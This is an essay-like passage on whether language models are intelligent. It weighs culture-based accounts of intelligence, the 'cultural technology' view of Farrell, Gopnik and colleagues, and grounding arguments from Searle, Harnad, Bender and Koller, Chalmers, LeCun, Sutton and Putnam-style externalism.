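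In the interview with Crockett, Agüera y Arcas replied to such examples that people judge machines by a stricter standard than they judge one another. At a public debate he gave the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell three or four of the questions that supposedly showed models' lack of common sense, and she got one wrong too. This is a fair answer to anyone who treats a single mistake as proof, but a weaker one to Tenenbaum, whose example concerns a whole contest. A teenager who gets full marks on the AIME would be very unlikely to lose a quarter of the marks on a paper for nine-year-olds, because people's advanced skills usually depend on simple ones. GPT-5.2 seems to have had some of the advanced skills without everything that supports them in a person. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so the example is better evidence of how unevenly a model can acquire skills than of what current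 models can do.

Evans and colleagues, working with other researchers, found that the written reasoning of two models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, often resembled a debate in which different points of view questioned and corrected each other. When the researchers strengthened this conversational style, accuracy on hard problems improved. In related work, models became more conversational during reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. Arguing is one of the oldest ways people check each other's ideas, and the models probably learned it from human writing and kept it because it helped. Evans and colleagues call this a "society of thought", which may be too grand a name for one network that writes in several voices. Still, it is a good example of a model using a cultural tool rather than merely describing it.

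It also doesn't matter much here that models need so much more text than people do, though Lupyan and colleagues give this difference as a reason not to press the analogy too far. Someone who takes ten years to learn Latin may still know it as well as anyone.

**Whether using the tools is enough.** Agüera y Arcas (2025), in *What is Intelligence?*, defends this step with functionalism, the doctrine that a thing is what it does. He argues that an artificial kidney made of carbon tubes would be a kidney if it did a kidney's work, and that a system that does everything intelligence does is likewise intelligent.

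A pocket calculator is a counterexample. It contains arithmetic in perfectly usable form, but hardly anyone calls it intelligent, because it can't tell when a problem calls for division or notice that an answer makes no sense. Defenders can accept this and reply that models, unlike calculators, choose among thousands of tools and combine them. But then intelligence depends partly on choosing well, which having many tools doesn't guarantee. So "usable" in the premise has to mean that the learner can also recognise when to apply the tool.

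Others would reserve the word "intelligent" for those who make new tools. Agüera y Arcas told Crockett that models were close to making discoveries of their own, but that this standard would exclude most people. The premise about what people owe to culture implies that most people invent very little of what they know, so anyone who accepts it has to agree with him about the standard.

One can also accept that models depend on culture and deny that they are intelligent agents. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) classes them with earlier tools for learning from other people. James Evans co-wrote both that article and the one about the cultural ratchet, and the later article cites the earlier one with approval. Both positions hold that models get their abilities from culture, but they disagree about whether those abilities amount to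 intelligence.

### A library, a person without language and a model in 1950

Legg and Hutter were surely right to rule out the location version's implication that a great library is more intelligent than any of its readers. A library may hold a hundred explanations of long division, but it can't divide. If no one could read, the books would still exist, but no one could use them to solve problems.

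Evans and colleagues can avoid this difficulty because for them intelligence belongs to people, institutions and records working together. The Sumerian accounts were part of an intelligent system only as long as scribes kept them. This position is more plausible than dhealy's, but it makes intelligence depend on somebody applying what the texts contain. A running model does apply it, and can divide two numbers even if no book contains that calculation. The same model's weights do nothing on a switched-off computer, just as books do nothing on a shelf. If a model is intelligent, the intelligence belongs to the system while it runs, not to the text it learned from.

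A person who grew up without language is in nearly the opposite situation, with a healthy brain and very little culture. *Limits to Learning* cites feral children, who grew up with almost no human contact, as evidence of how much people depend on culture. Their cases are hard to interpret because they also suffered severe neglect. Still, it is fairly clear that a person without language would have no algebra, probably no exact concept of a number like 37, and a poorer grasp of other people's minds. But she could still recognise objects, find her way home, learn from her mistakes and plan a few hours ahead, as many animals can.

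Before training, a language model's weights are little more than random numbers, and the model can do none of these things. Without culture, a person would still have a good deal of intelligence, but a language model would have almost none. The culture-as-intelligence view therefore describes language models better than people, although its defenders developed it largely by thinking about people. It does not describe all machines. *Limits to Learning* itself mentions AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself and within days surpassed what people had learned over centuries.

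With today's chips and training programs, engineers in 1950 could have built AlphaGo Zero, which needs only the rules of Go. A language model would have been much harder, because almost no text existed in a form a computer could read. *War and Peace* takes up about three megabytes. If a token is about four characters long, the 15.5 trillion tokens used to pre-train Kimi K2 would fill about 20 million books of that length. A thousand typists who each entered 60 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would produce about 9 billion tokens a year, so they would need about 1,700 years to type that much text.

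A model trained on a year of the typists' work would probably write decent English but reason poorly. Tenenbaum describes a similar pattern in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. It learned from more text than a person encounters in a lifetime, but far less than its successors did. It captured the rules of language well but fell far short on tasks that require reasoning about causes or people. GPT-2 was also a much smaller network, so lack of text was not its only limitation. An enormous network would learn more from the typists' work, but it could not learn methods that appeared nowhere in it.

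The culture of 1950 included relativity, quantum mechanics and most of the mathematics that undergraduates learn today. If intelligence simply lay in the culture, there was plenty of it then, but the model could not have accessed it. This supports the causal version, because the same network would be far less capable with less text, and the component version, because it would lack particular methods and concepts. A child born in 1950 could become a physicist after hearing and reading far fewer words than the typists produced in a year. This must be partly because she learned more from each word. She also had parents who answered her questions, objects to handle and years to try things out, and the comparison alone cannot show how much of her advantage came from these.

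## The case that models are cultural tools rather than intelligent agents

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science* in March 2025, the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans argue that a model connects its user with other people, much as a library catalogue connects a reader with authors. On their account, a job applicant who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is dealing with thousands of earlier applicants, millions of other letter writers and the workers who rated the model's answers during training, although she will probably feel that the chatbot wrote the letter for her, as a clever friend might.

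The four suggest that large models might matter as much as print did. But they deny that the models are intelligent agents, or that companies could turn them into agents by adding more data and computing power.

### Prices, bureaucratic categories and catalogues

A card in a library catalogue gives a book's author, title, subject and shelf. A reader can find one book among a million because the card leaves out nearly everything in the book. Farrell, Gopnik and their co-authors call such summaries *lossy*, meaning they are incomplete and selective, and nobody could reconstruct the original from them.

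Prices also leave out information. If flour becomes more expensive, a baker knows to waste less of it, whether the cause was a drought or a war. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that markets work because prices compress so much detail into one usable number. But that number may omit something important, such as the harm done by carbon emissions. Central banks likewise watched a few key variables before 2008 and paid little attention to the housing market, where the financial crisis was building.

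Bureaucratic categories can also favour some people over others. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) gives an example from nineteenth-century Chicago, where traders sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect every load. Grain elevator owners bought from farmers and could then mix good grain with poorer grain until the mixture just qualified for a higher grade. The farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain how such a technical-looking system was unfair to them.

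Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, explains that a language model loses detail because it must treat some different-looking passages as similar. Most of the prompts people type weren't in its training data, and grouping passages this way lets it respond sensibly to them. How it groups them determines which differences it ignores. Training rewards good performance on average, so models tend to do worst on rare cases. If a government asks the public to comment on a planned regulation, a model can sort thousands of comments by theme, but Farrell and Shalizi warn that it may miss the one that describes a problem no official had thought of.

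Unlike a catalogue, a model can also condense ornate prose into plain language or combine material from many sources. This makes models similar to markets and bureaucracies, which reorganise information as well as summarise it.

The comparison explains some typical errors of models, but it does not show that models lack intelligence, because brains also summarise. Farrell and Shalizi themselves write that no organism can grasp its surroundings in full detail. Macaques, for example, use signals of submission to keep track of who could beat whom, so they need not remember every fight. If a lossy summary can be part of a macaque's intelligence, anyone who denies that a model is intelligent needs some other reason.

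### What makes something an intelligent agent

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues base the distinction on what people and other animals can do. An intelligent agent perceives and acts on a changing external world, builds new models of it, revises them as evidence accumulates, and then designs new goals. Prices and catalogues only pass on and organise beliefs and values that someone else had to form first. Copying others would be pointless if nobody ever discovered anything new. They see no reason in principle why a machine could not become an agent, since brains manage it. They mention robots as machines that attempt this, but in 2025 they judged all such systems to be far from human abilities.

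Gopnik studies how small children learn, and this shapes her idea of an agent. In *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology* (2025), an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen for Conversations with Tyler, she describes a video of her two-year-old son with a spoon and a whole avocado. He bangs the avocado, picks it up and turns it over. He eats little of it, but he is finding out what he can do with a spoon and an avocado. She thinks scientists work this way more often than they admit in their grant proposals. She also calls a kitten a genuinely intelligent agent, but adds that a new kitten will probably not change the world much, whereas print, a cultural technology, changed it radically. Calling models cultural technologies therefore does not belittle them.

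### From stone soup to mechanised tradition

Shalizi calls this position "Gopnikism", a word he thinks he coined in late 2022 or early 2023. In *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, Farrell (2025) traces the position to an article by Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik, who compared models with writing, print, libraries and language. Drawing partly on an experiment with children, they argued that models are poor at useful innovation because they have no direct contact with the world.

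Gopnik later put the idea into stories. *The Golem vs. Stone Soup* (Gopnik, 2024) contrasts two of them. The first is about a golem, a lifeless thing to which people have given a mind, and she thinks this picture misleads people about AI. In the second, the folk tale of stone soup, travellers promise to make soup from stones, and the soup is good because the villagers add their own food. In Gopnik's version, quoted in *Involuntary Stone Soup AI* (lmorchard, 2025), technology executives promise general intelligence from a few algorithms and say it will be even better if users add text and images. lmorchard points out that the real companies took people's text and images without waiting for them to contribute. *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (Gopnik, 2026) adds a third story, about a digital child.

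Shalizi draws on the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence and intellect. For Barzun, *intelligence* belongs to a living person and dies with her unless she records what she has worked out. *Intellect* is the common stock of signs, methods and habits that earlier acts of intelligence have left behind. Inventing the alphabet took intelligence, but millions of people who could never have invented it have learned it, and Charlemagne was intelligent without learning it. Shalizi holds that models give people access to intellect but do not supply intelligence.

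His slides for a 2026 workshop, *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, turn this into a short argument. Generative AI retrieves and combines information by formula. Much of human culture is also formulaic, and formulas are traditions. Generative AI is therefore mechanised tradition. Shalizi does not mean this as an insult to AI or to human culture. He says that scientific papers, for example, follow a fixed pattern so that readers can quickly find out which chemicals the researchers used.

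The argument is persuasive about models' output but less persuasive about the models themselves. Shalizi mentions the singers of oral epics, who also relied on formulas. These singers were intelligent agents using traditional material, so formulaic output cannot show that its source is merely a store of tradition.

In May 2026 Farrell and Shalizi went further and called it a "category error" to regard large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They focus mostly on social effects, such as who gains when an AI summary replaces an official's judgment. They say that current AI, like markets and bureaucracies, has no intentions, although people often talk as if all three did. Farrell describes a possible explanation from the anthropologist Scott Atran, who argues that human brains detect agents so readily that people see faces in clouds and hear voices in the wind. Chatbots may well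 trigger the same reaction. But people also use this ability to notice real predators, so the theory explains how people could mistake chatbots for agents but doesn't show that they are mistaken.

### The same premise, and James Evans on both sides

On both the tool view and the culture-as-intelligence view, people and models depend on accumulated culture. The difference is that the culture-as-intelligence view locates intelligence largely in what people transmit, whereas the tool view locates it in the minds that create and revise this material, so a model receives only what those minds produce.

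The wording of Evans's two articles shows the difference. The 2025 article says that bureaucracies and other social technologies would achieve nothing without the abilities of individuals. A year later, Evans and colleagues wrote that a Sumerian accounting system was more intelligent than the scribe who ran it. The earlier article calls large models "fundamentally different from intelligent agents", while the later one predicts a growth of intelligence in which "most of those minds will be non-biological". The later article also cites the earlier one for the idea that models contain "social intelligence in externalized form", although the earlier one had referred to information that people have accumulated. The two camps disagree mainly about whether what models contain is information or intelligence.

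Both articles reject the idea of a single superintelligent machine, and the 2025 article already proposed "society-like" groups of models that would debate each other. Co-authors also compromise on wording, so it is unclear how far Evans changed his mind. His two articles do show that a person can accept the same facts about where models get their abilities and still choose either description.

Barzun's distinction clarifies the choice but cannot settle it. If "intelligence" is reserved for creating and revising, as he proposes, a model that only passed things on would not be intelligent, but one that created and revised would be, even if it had learned to do so from human writing.

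### Whether a cultural technology can also be an agent

For Shalizi, a cultural technology is one that changes how culture passes from mind to mind. Agents can also have this effect on other people. A reference librarian helps readers find books, summarises them and suggests connections, which is much of what models do for their users. She is not a technology, but the example shows that someone can do this work and still be an agent with her own goals. She counts as an agent because of her other abilities.

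Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues allow for this. They write that large models should not be viewed "primarily" as agents, and argue separately that models lack an agent's abilities. Farrell also describes a rival account that links the two ideas, from the AI researcher Murray Shanahan and his co-authors, who regard a chatbot as playing roles picked up from human writing, with no true self behind them. On Farrell's reading, this explains how such technology can animate a whole body of culture "for agentic purposes".

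Shalizi more bluntly rejects the idea that models are agents. He says that a model told to be an agent produces the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent, which does not make it one. He adds that models lack goals even in the sense that a thermostat has them.

That is a strong reply if the model only produces text for someone to read. But suppose a developer connects the model to a computer and asks it to repair a program. The model writes a command, the computer runs it, and the error message becomes part of the model's next input. The model keeps changing the program and rerunning the tests until they pass, much as a thermostat keeps measuring the temperature and switching the heating on or off until the room reaches the chosen setting. Even if the network alone has no goal, it is hard to see why the network, computer and tests together would have less of one than a thermostat.

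Shalizi also describes training as fitting a model to the distribution of text that people have written. He concedes in a footnote that developers can aim at a different distribution, and that learning from human ratings does this to some extent. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers moves models further from imitation.

### The criteria and current models

Some systems that run on language models now meet the first criterion, perceiving and acting on a changing world. They read files, run programs and respond to the results. Evans and colleagues point to OpenClaw, an open-source platform for building agents that persist on a computer. Such systems act mostly in a digital world, and Gopnik told Cowen in October 2025 that there was a "giant gap" between language models and what robots have to do. But the criterion doesn't require a physical world, and a system that changes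 files on a computer is acting on something outside itself.

Cowen objected in the interview that reasoning models can prove theorems and make small discoveries. Gopnik answered that these models find patterns of reasoning in human text and reproduce them elsewhere, like a child who has learned the formula for multiplication. She said she would be impressed if models designed experiments that revealed something new about the world.

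A year later, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested part of this by giving models eight new, open-ended problems from AI research. Models had to design experiments one after another and draw conclusions from the results. In all, 24 human experts took part, and the standard for each problem was the best attempt by any expert who tried it. A model that reaches the expert's score with half the computing power for experiments counts as twice as efficient. By this measure, the leading models doubled their efficiency about every 14 months from 2023 to December 2025, and have doubled it about every three months since.

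The result suggests that models are quickly getting better at revising their ideas in light of evidence. It does not fully meet Gopnik's challenge, because people chose the problems and all of them were in AI research, where a computer can run every experiment. But her comparison with a multiplication formula is a poor fit for this work, since no formula determines which experiment to try after a surprising result.

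Models still differ from people in how long a revision lasts. Farrell and Shalizi note that companies rarely update a leading model because training is so expensive. Between updates, an agent can keep notes, but its weights stay the same, whereas a toddler who learns something about avocados has changed for good. This limits lasting learning more than agency. Some people with brain damage can no longer form lasting memories but can still work out a puzzle and correct their mistakes as they go.

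Farrell and Shalizi also cite research suggesting that models become less coherent, or "hot messes", the longer they reason, and that making models larger will not readily solve this. If so, models may be unreliable agents on long tasks. Unreliability alone does not disqualify them as intelligent agents, since people also lose track of long arguments.

Designing new goals is the criterion that models meet least well. A model that repairs a program sets itself smaller goals, such as finding the function that fails, but a person usually sets the main one. Models also seem to be weaker at choosing what is worth doing than at doing it. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 research proposals from six models with work that human researchers later published. The models reached only 18% of the human level at matching the researchers' ideas. Matching is an imperfect measure, because an original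 idea would not match anything. However, experts who did not know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest ratings to those whose ideas no human paper shared, so most of the unusual ideas were probably not overlooked opportunities.

Gopnik's kitten makes this criterion hard to apply. A kitten inherits its desire for food, warmth and play, and most of what it wants on a given day serves those desires. If choosing to stalk a piece of string counts as designing a new goal, then a model's choice of a smaller goal should probably count too. If a new goal has to be something like a scientist's decision to study a neglected disease, the kitten does not meet the criterion. A kitten does act without being asked, whereas most models wait for a prompt, but a person can set up an agent that keeps running and looks for work. The criteria can still separate an independent human researcher from a model,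 but they cannot easily include every kitten while excluding every model.

### Whether models have a conception of truth

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues also claim that models "hallucinate", or state falsehoods fluently, because they "have no conception of truth and falsity". In the interview, Gopnik attributes this to how models learn, saying that even a baby's learning aims at truth, while developers train a model to produce what people will like. Cowen replied that hallucinations were becoming much rarer. That alone does not refute her, since a new edition of an encyclopedia may also contain fewer errors without having any conception of truth.

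Better evidence comes from *calibration*, the match between confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated forecaster is right about 80% of the time when she is 80% sure. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2022 that large models were well calibrated on many multiple-choice questions and could often estimate whether their own answers were correct. But OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pre-training and less so after further training, which partly supports Gopnik's suspicion of training models to please people. Calibration also doesn't require any idea of truth, since a barometer with a suitable scale could give well-calibrated chances of rain.

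Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave models simple true and false statements, such as claims about which country a city is in, and recorded the activity inside the network. They found a direction in that activity that separated true statements from false ones, and it often worked on new subjects too. When they shifted the activity along this direction, a model would treat false statements as true, or true ones as false. Unlike anything in a barometer, this internal difference affected what the model did with a statement.

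These findings have limits. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) showed that some earlier methods of this kind failed when the researchers added "not" to the statements. A network might also be tracking what most people believe, which is correct about the location of Paris but wrong about some popular myths. Farrell and Shalizi are cautious about such research in general, and write that some of a network's internal summaries may not correspond to any human concept. They also say that a model may give no sign when it is given a kind of case it handles badly, though they mention research on detecting this.

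The 2025 claim is therefore too strong if it means that nothing inside a model distinguishes true statements from false ones. Gopnik's point about what models learn to aim at holds up better, except in mathematics and programming, where developers also reward models for answers that pass a check. In other areas, models still differ greatly from babies. A baby who is wrong about where a ball has rolled will reach for it and find nothing there. If a model gives the wrong date for a battle, nothing corrects it unless a person or a program checks the answer.

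## The case that understanding needs contact with the world

Language models write fluently about coconuts, toothache and the far side of the Moon, although they have never encountered any of them. Critics conclude that the models do not understand these words, because nothing connects the words to the things they refer to. In a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language-processing researchers surveyed thought that text alone could give a model some real understanding of language. Much of the dispute goes back to three thought experiments, which people often treat as one argument although they support different conclusions.

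### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined himself locked in a room with a large stock of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, but he has an English rulebook for choosing which symbols to hand out in response to those that come in. He can follow it by looking only at the symbols' shapes. People outside send in stories and questions, and treat his replies as answers. One story might be about a man who gets a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. If they ask whether the man ate the hamburger, Searle hands out the Chinese for "no", as a native speaker would, without knowing that the story is about food.

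The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. By following the rules, Searle does everything that a computer running the same program would do.
2. Searle understands no Chinese.
3. So running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

If the premises are true, running a program is not enough to produce understanding, however good the answers are. The argument does not show that machines cannot understand. Searle thought that brains are machines of a kind, and that anything with the same causal powers as a brain could think too. The argument also sets no limit on what a computer can do, since the man in the room gives perfect answers.

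According to the *systems reply*, both premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow. The man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and the notes, and the whole system may understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that if he memorised the rules and did all the work in his head, the whole system would be inside him and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

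This answer assumes that nothing inside a person can understand what the person does not. But people's visual systems work out distances from small differences between the images in the two eyes, a calculation most people could not do themselves. The picture of a clerk with a rulebook may also be a poor guide to very large programs. A network with 100 billion weights can take about 100 billion multiplications to produce one token. A clerk doing one per second would need more than 3,000 years per token, and it is hard to have a reliable intuition about such a clerk. Searle was right, though, that defenders of the system cannot simply point to its good answers, because the dispute is about whether good answers are enough.

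The Chinese room also gives little support to the view that chatbots lack understanding because they lack contact with the world. Searle considered a robot with a camera and movable arms, and replied that the camera would only send the man in the room more symbols. If he was right, a robot's program would not produce understanding any more than a chatbot's does.

### The dictionary and the octopus

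The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave contact with the world a much larger role. In his 1990 thought experiment, retold in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023), a learner who knows no language has to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each definition the learner looks up contains only more unknown words. Harnad called this the *symbol grounding problem*. If symbols can get their meaning only from a connection to something other than symbols, then the symbols in a system that has nothing else mean something only to the people who read them.

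The argument requires contact with the world for only some words, because a person can learn most of her vocabulary through other words. In *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), Harnad and colleagues treated a dictionary as a network of words that define one another. Definitions go round in circles, so nobody can learn all the words from the dictionary alone, but somebody who already knows a suitable set can learn the rest from definitions. For example, a reader who finds that "big" means "not small" and "small" means "not big" has learned neither word. If she already knows "not" and has seen what people call big, she can work out "small". Harnad and colleagues say that humans can get their starting words through the senses and movement, or from something innate.

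In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller devised a thought experiment about language models. Two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. It has never seen a coconut or a tree, and has no idea that the signals are about anything.

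Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between words and what speakers intend to convey, which is usually about something outside language. The octopus receives only the words, as does a model trained on text alone. If nobody can learn a relation by observing only one side of it, neither can learn meaning. Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus would eventually give itself away, for instance when an islander asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that models often give plausible answers to such questions, so they change the story so that the islanders never notice. Models' successes then don't count against the argument, but the story no longer shows that text-trained systems will perform badly. Experiments can test what a network learns from text, but they can't settle whether a perfect imitation would mean anything.

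Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that a word's meaning is largely its *conceptual role*, the way it relates to other concepts, and does not come from the object it refers to. People understand "justice" and "perpetual motion machine", though they cannot point to either. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" depends on concepts such as payment and delivery rather than on a particular kind of object. If a country made its stamps from glass or sold them as electronic tags, people would still recognise them as stamps because they buy them and attach them to letters to pay for delivery. Text contains evidence of how concepts relate because people's concepts shaped what they wrote, just as the moon's movements contain evidence about gravity because gravity causes them.

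The theory works best for words such as "and", whose meanings consist entirely in how they combine statements. It also works well for "treaty" and "prime number", but has more trouble with "left". Suppose somebody swapped "left" and "right" in every text ever written. The texts would now describe most people as writing with their left hands and having hearts on the right, but nearly all the relations between words would stay the same. A learner with only the text could know a great deal about left and right without being able to tell which side was which. Coelho Mollo and Millière make the general point that many different networks of concepts can be internally consistent, so something else has to determine which one fits the actual world.

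Piantadosi and Hill regard reference as one optional part of a concept's role, and accept that the octopus lacks some of what people know about coconuts, including their appearance. Their account still supports the culture-as-intelligence view for cultural tools such as algebra and contracts, which depend mainly on relations.

### Four meanings of "grounding"

People who say that a model lacks grounding may have any of four things in mind:

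- **Sensory input.** A person has seen, smelled and tasted coconuts.
- **Bodily action.** She has picked one up, shaken it and tried to open it, and found out what happened.
- **Causal links to referents.** Her use of the word goes back, through however many other people, to actual coconuts.
- **Something at stake.** It matters to her whether she is right, because she is hungry or could hurt herself.

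A person or device can have some of these without the others. A historian has a causal link to Julius Caesar through documents, but has never seen him. A webcam receives light from the street, but what happens there makes no difference to it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière separate sensory input from reference by imagining brain implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do throughout their lives. Engineers then train a network to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network's words would be closely connected with sights, sounds and movements, but it would have dealt only with other people's recordings of things. It would probably contain much more information about physical objects than a text model does, but showing that its internal states were about those objects would still take a separate argument.

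### Seeing and thinking

Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, gives the simplest form of the argument from sensory input: language models have no senses, genuine thought requires senses, and so language models have no genuine thought. He mainly disputes the claim that thought requires senses. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna argued that a man who came into existence floating in the air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that they could not touch, would still be sure that he existed. Chalmers goes further and imagines a *pure thinker* that has never had any senses or mental images. He sees no contradiction in the idea that it could judge that one plus one is two, or prove that there are infinitely many primes. If it could, then not all thought requires senses.

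A pure thinker, one without senses, could not fully grasp "red", "painful" or "loud", and would not know how to ride a bicycle. It might understand space only as mathematics. It would gain a lot if it could also read and write. After reading that Obama came from Hawaii and became president, for example, it could think about Obama and not just about some person who fits a description. But its grasp of "red" would remain incomplete. Chalmers claims that language models' lack of senses does not rule out their thinking, but he does not claim that they do think.

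Chalmers's reply refutes the claim that thought without senses is impossible, but it does much less to explain how a system could learn to think. A pure thinker is imagined as already able to think, so we can conceive of one without explaining where its concepts came from. Chalmers himself believes that a human with no working senses from birth would very probably never develop thought.

Agüera y Arcas argued in 2021 that language can make up for missing senses, and mentioned Helen Keller and other deaf-blind people. Efimov, Dubrovsky and Matveev answer with a Soviet case in Philosophy Now's *Turing, Minds & A.I* (2023). Four pupils from a school for deaf-blind children in Zagorsk graduated in psychology from Moscow State University. All four had learned to speak before they lost their sight and hearing. Two still had some hearing, and the other two could see well enough to travel around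 the city alone. Official accounts nevertheless said that they had been completely deaf and blind from birth, and presented their success as proof that teachers could form a mind from nothing. Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, and still had touch, smell and taste. These cases show that people can manage with much less sensory input than usual, but they are not evidence about a learner with none.

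The AI researcher Yann LeCun has tried to put numbers on what text-trained models miss. In early 2024 he compared the data that a large model reads with what a four-year-old has seen. He assumed that the child has been awake for 16,000 hours, about 11 hours a day, and that her two optic nerves together have two million fibres, each carrying ten bytes a second:

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2{,}000{,}000 \times 10 \approx 1.15 \times 10^{15} \text{ bytes}$$

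LeCun assumed that a language model is trained on ten trillion tokens of two bytes each, or $2 \times 10^{13}$ bytes, which is more text than anyone could read in thousands of lifetimes. By his estimate, a child takes in more than 50 times as much data in four years. He concluded that text alone will not lead to human-level intelligence.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. In later talks, LeCun used about one byte per second for each nerve fibre and about 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each, which makes the two amounts almost equal. The child's view can also be measured as compressed video. Rothschild gives 2.5 megabytes for 30 seconds at the quality of a very poor video call. At that rate, 16,000 hours of the child's view would take up less space than the text used to pre-train Kimi K2, assuming about four bytes per token.

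| Assumptions | Child, in trillions of bytes | Text, in trillions of bytes | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, early 2024 | 1,150 | 20 | Child has 58 times as much |
| LeCun, later talks | 115 | 90 | Roughly equal |
| Poor-quality video and Kimi K2's text | 4.8 | 62 | Text has 13 times as much |

The last row is probably too low for a child, who can see detail that a poor video call loses. But the first row counts every repetition of the same wall and ceiling as new data. LeCun replies that repetition is useful, because a learner can discover how the world works only if one moment helps predict the next. That may be true, but it means the number of bytes is a poor measure of what anyone learns, since a television showing static produces far more data than a physics textbook contains.

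Children who are born blind are a more serious problem for the calculation. They receive almost none of these visual bytes, yet they learn to talk, reason and find their way around. Their success shows that the quantity of visual data cannot be what makes the difference, although it does not show that text would be enough, because they still have touch, hearing and movement. LeCun's argument is more convincing without the arithmetic. Even a small child gets detailed information about physical objects, much of which people leave out when they write.

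### Acting and finding out

In *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, Tan and Jaiswal (2023) argue that a description is always somebody's interpretation and leaves out most of the situation. Suppose someone asks, "Can I eat this banana?" The answer depends on whether it is ripe, whether it belongs to someone else and whether it is made of wax. Even the rule about ripeness ultimately depends on people having eaten bananas of a similar colour without harm. They also think that most AI researchers would accept a machine as generally intelligent only after it had successfully operated a robot for a long time in uncontrolled surroundings.

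The claim about robots is separate from the one about the banana. It concerns what would persuade people, and critics dispute whether general intelligence needs a body at all. The banana is a better argument for contact with the world, though only the first people to try bananas needed that contact to learn about them. Everyone else could learn from their report, and so can a model. But nobody can tell from the report whether the object on the table is a real banana or a wax one.

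Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made a more general argument in a September 2025 interview with Patel. He said that intelligence is about achieving goals. An animal tries something, sees what happens and adjusts, whereas a network that imitates text learns what a person would say in a given situation, not what would happen if the network itself acted. Sutton does not count predicting the next word as a goal, because the prediction changes nothing in the world. He also said that imitation gives the network no standard for finding out that it has said the wrong thing.

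In chess, for example, a network trained to predict the moves of weak players reduces its error by correctly predicting their blunders. A network that plays games and learns from the results tends to learn to avoid those blunders, because they often lead to losses. If Sutton's premises hold, a system trained only by imitation cannot learn which actions serve its own purposes, because it has no purposes and never sees the results of its own actions.

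Text does, however, record a lot of the feedback that other people got from the world. A chemist mixes two liquids and writes that the mixture turned blue. If a network predicts "red", the training program corrects it, and the correction ultimately comes from what happened in the flask. But the network could not choose the experiment or repeat it with less of one liquid. People learn much about causes by changing one thing and watching the result, while a network trained only on text must rely on changes that other people made and recorded.

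Sutton's objection applies most clearly to pre-training, and less to reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. When Patel raised mathematics, Sutton replied that working out the consequences of assumptions is very different from learning how the physical world behaves. That distinction is reasonable, but it narrows the objection. A model that writes a program, runs it and gets an error message has acted and received an answer that nobody wrote for it, though it learns very little about the physical world this way.

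Having something at stake is harder to separate from having a goal. The philosopher John Haugeland complained in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn. A model that gets a recipe wrong doesn't go hungry, as a cook might. Training does change a model's weights after poor answers, but this probably doesn't make anything matter to the model. Understanding may not require caring, though. Some brain injuries leave people almost indifferent to what happens to them, yet they can still understand a recipe. Defenders of the requirement could answer that these people learned the words while they still cared. That would make stakes important for learning, and perhaps for checking one's answers, but not part of understanding itself.

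### Borrowing reference from other people

The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out that many people cannot tell an elm from a beech. Suppose such a person points at an elm and says, "That's a beech." He has said something false, so his word "beech" must refer to beeches, although nothing he knows about the trees distinguishes them. It refers to beeches because experts can identify the trees and earlier speakers passed the word down with that use. What a word refers to therefore depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head, a view philosophers call *externalism*.

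Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) apply this idea to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* In their example, Luke has never met the mathematician Peano and has read only one sentence about him, which says that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke texts the sentence to a friend. It is false, since Gödel proved this, but it is still about Peano. If ants happened to leave tracks in the sand that looked exactly like this sentence, they would not be referring to anybody. Luke differs from the ants because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

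A model's training data contains words with the same kind of history. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore reject the inference from "the model receives only strings of symbols" to "its words cannot refer". Their reply applies to both the octopus and the dictionary examples. A text-trained model might be unable to tell which side is left, but its word "left" could still refer to left, just as Putnam's speaker refers to beeches without being able to recognise one. Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have proved that models' words refer, which depends on whether a model belongs to the community or has some other suitable connection to it.

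Membership in a linguistic community might require drawing the usual inferences, such as that an elm is a tree, which models do well. It might also require the right intentions. Speakers don't need beliefs that fit the person they refer to, or Luke would be talking about Gödel. Nor do they need explicit thoughts about their linguistic community, since small children can refer to things without them. Mandelkern and Linzen find it more plausible that a speaker needs an implicit intention to use a word for whatever the community uses it for. They leave open whether models have one.

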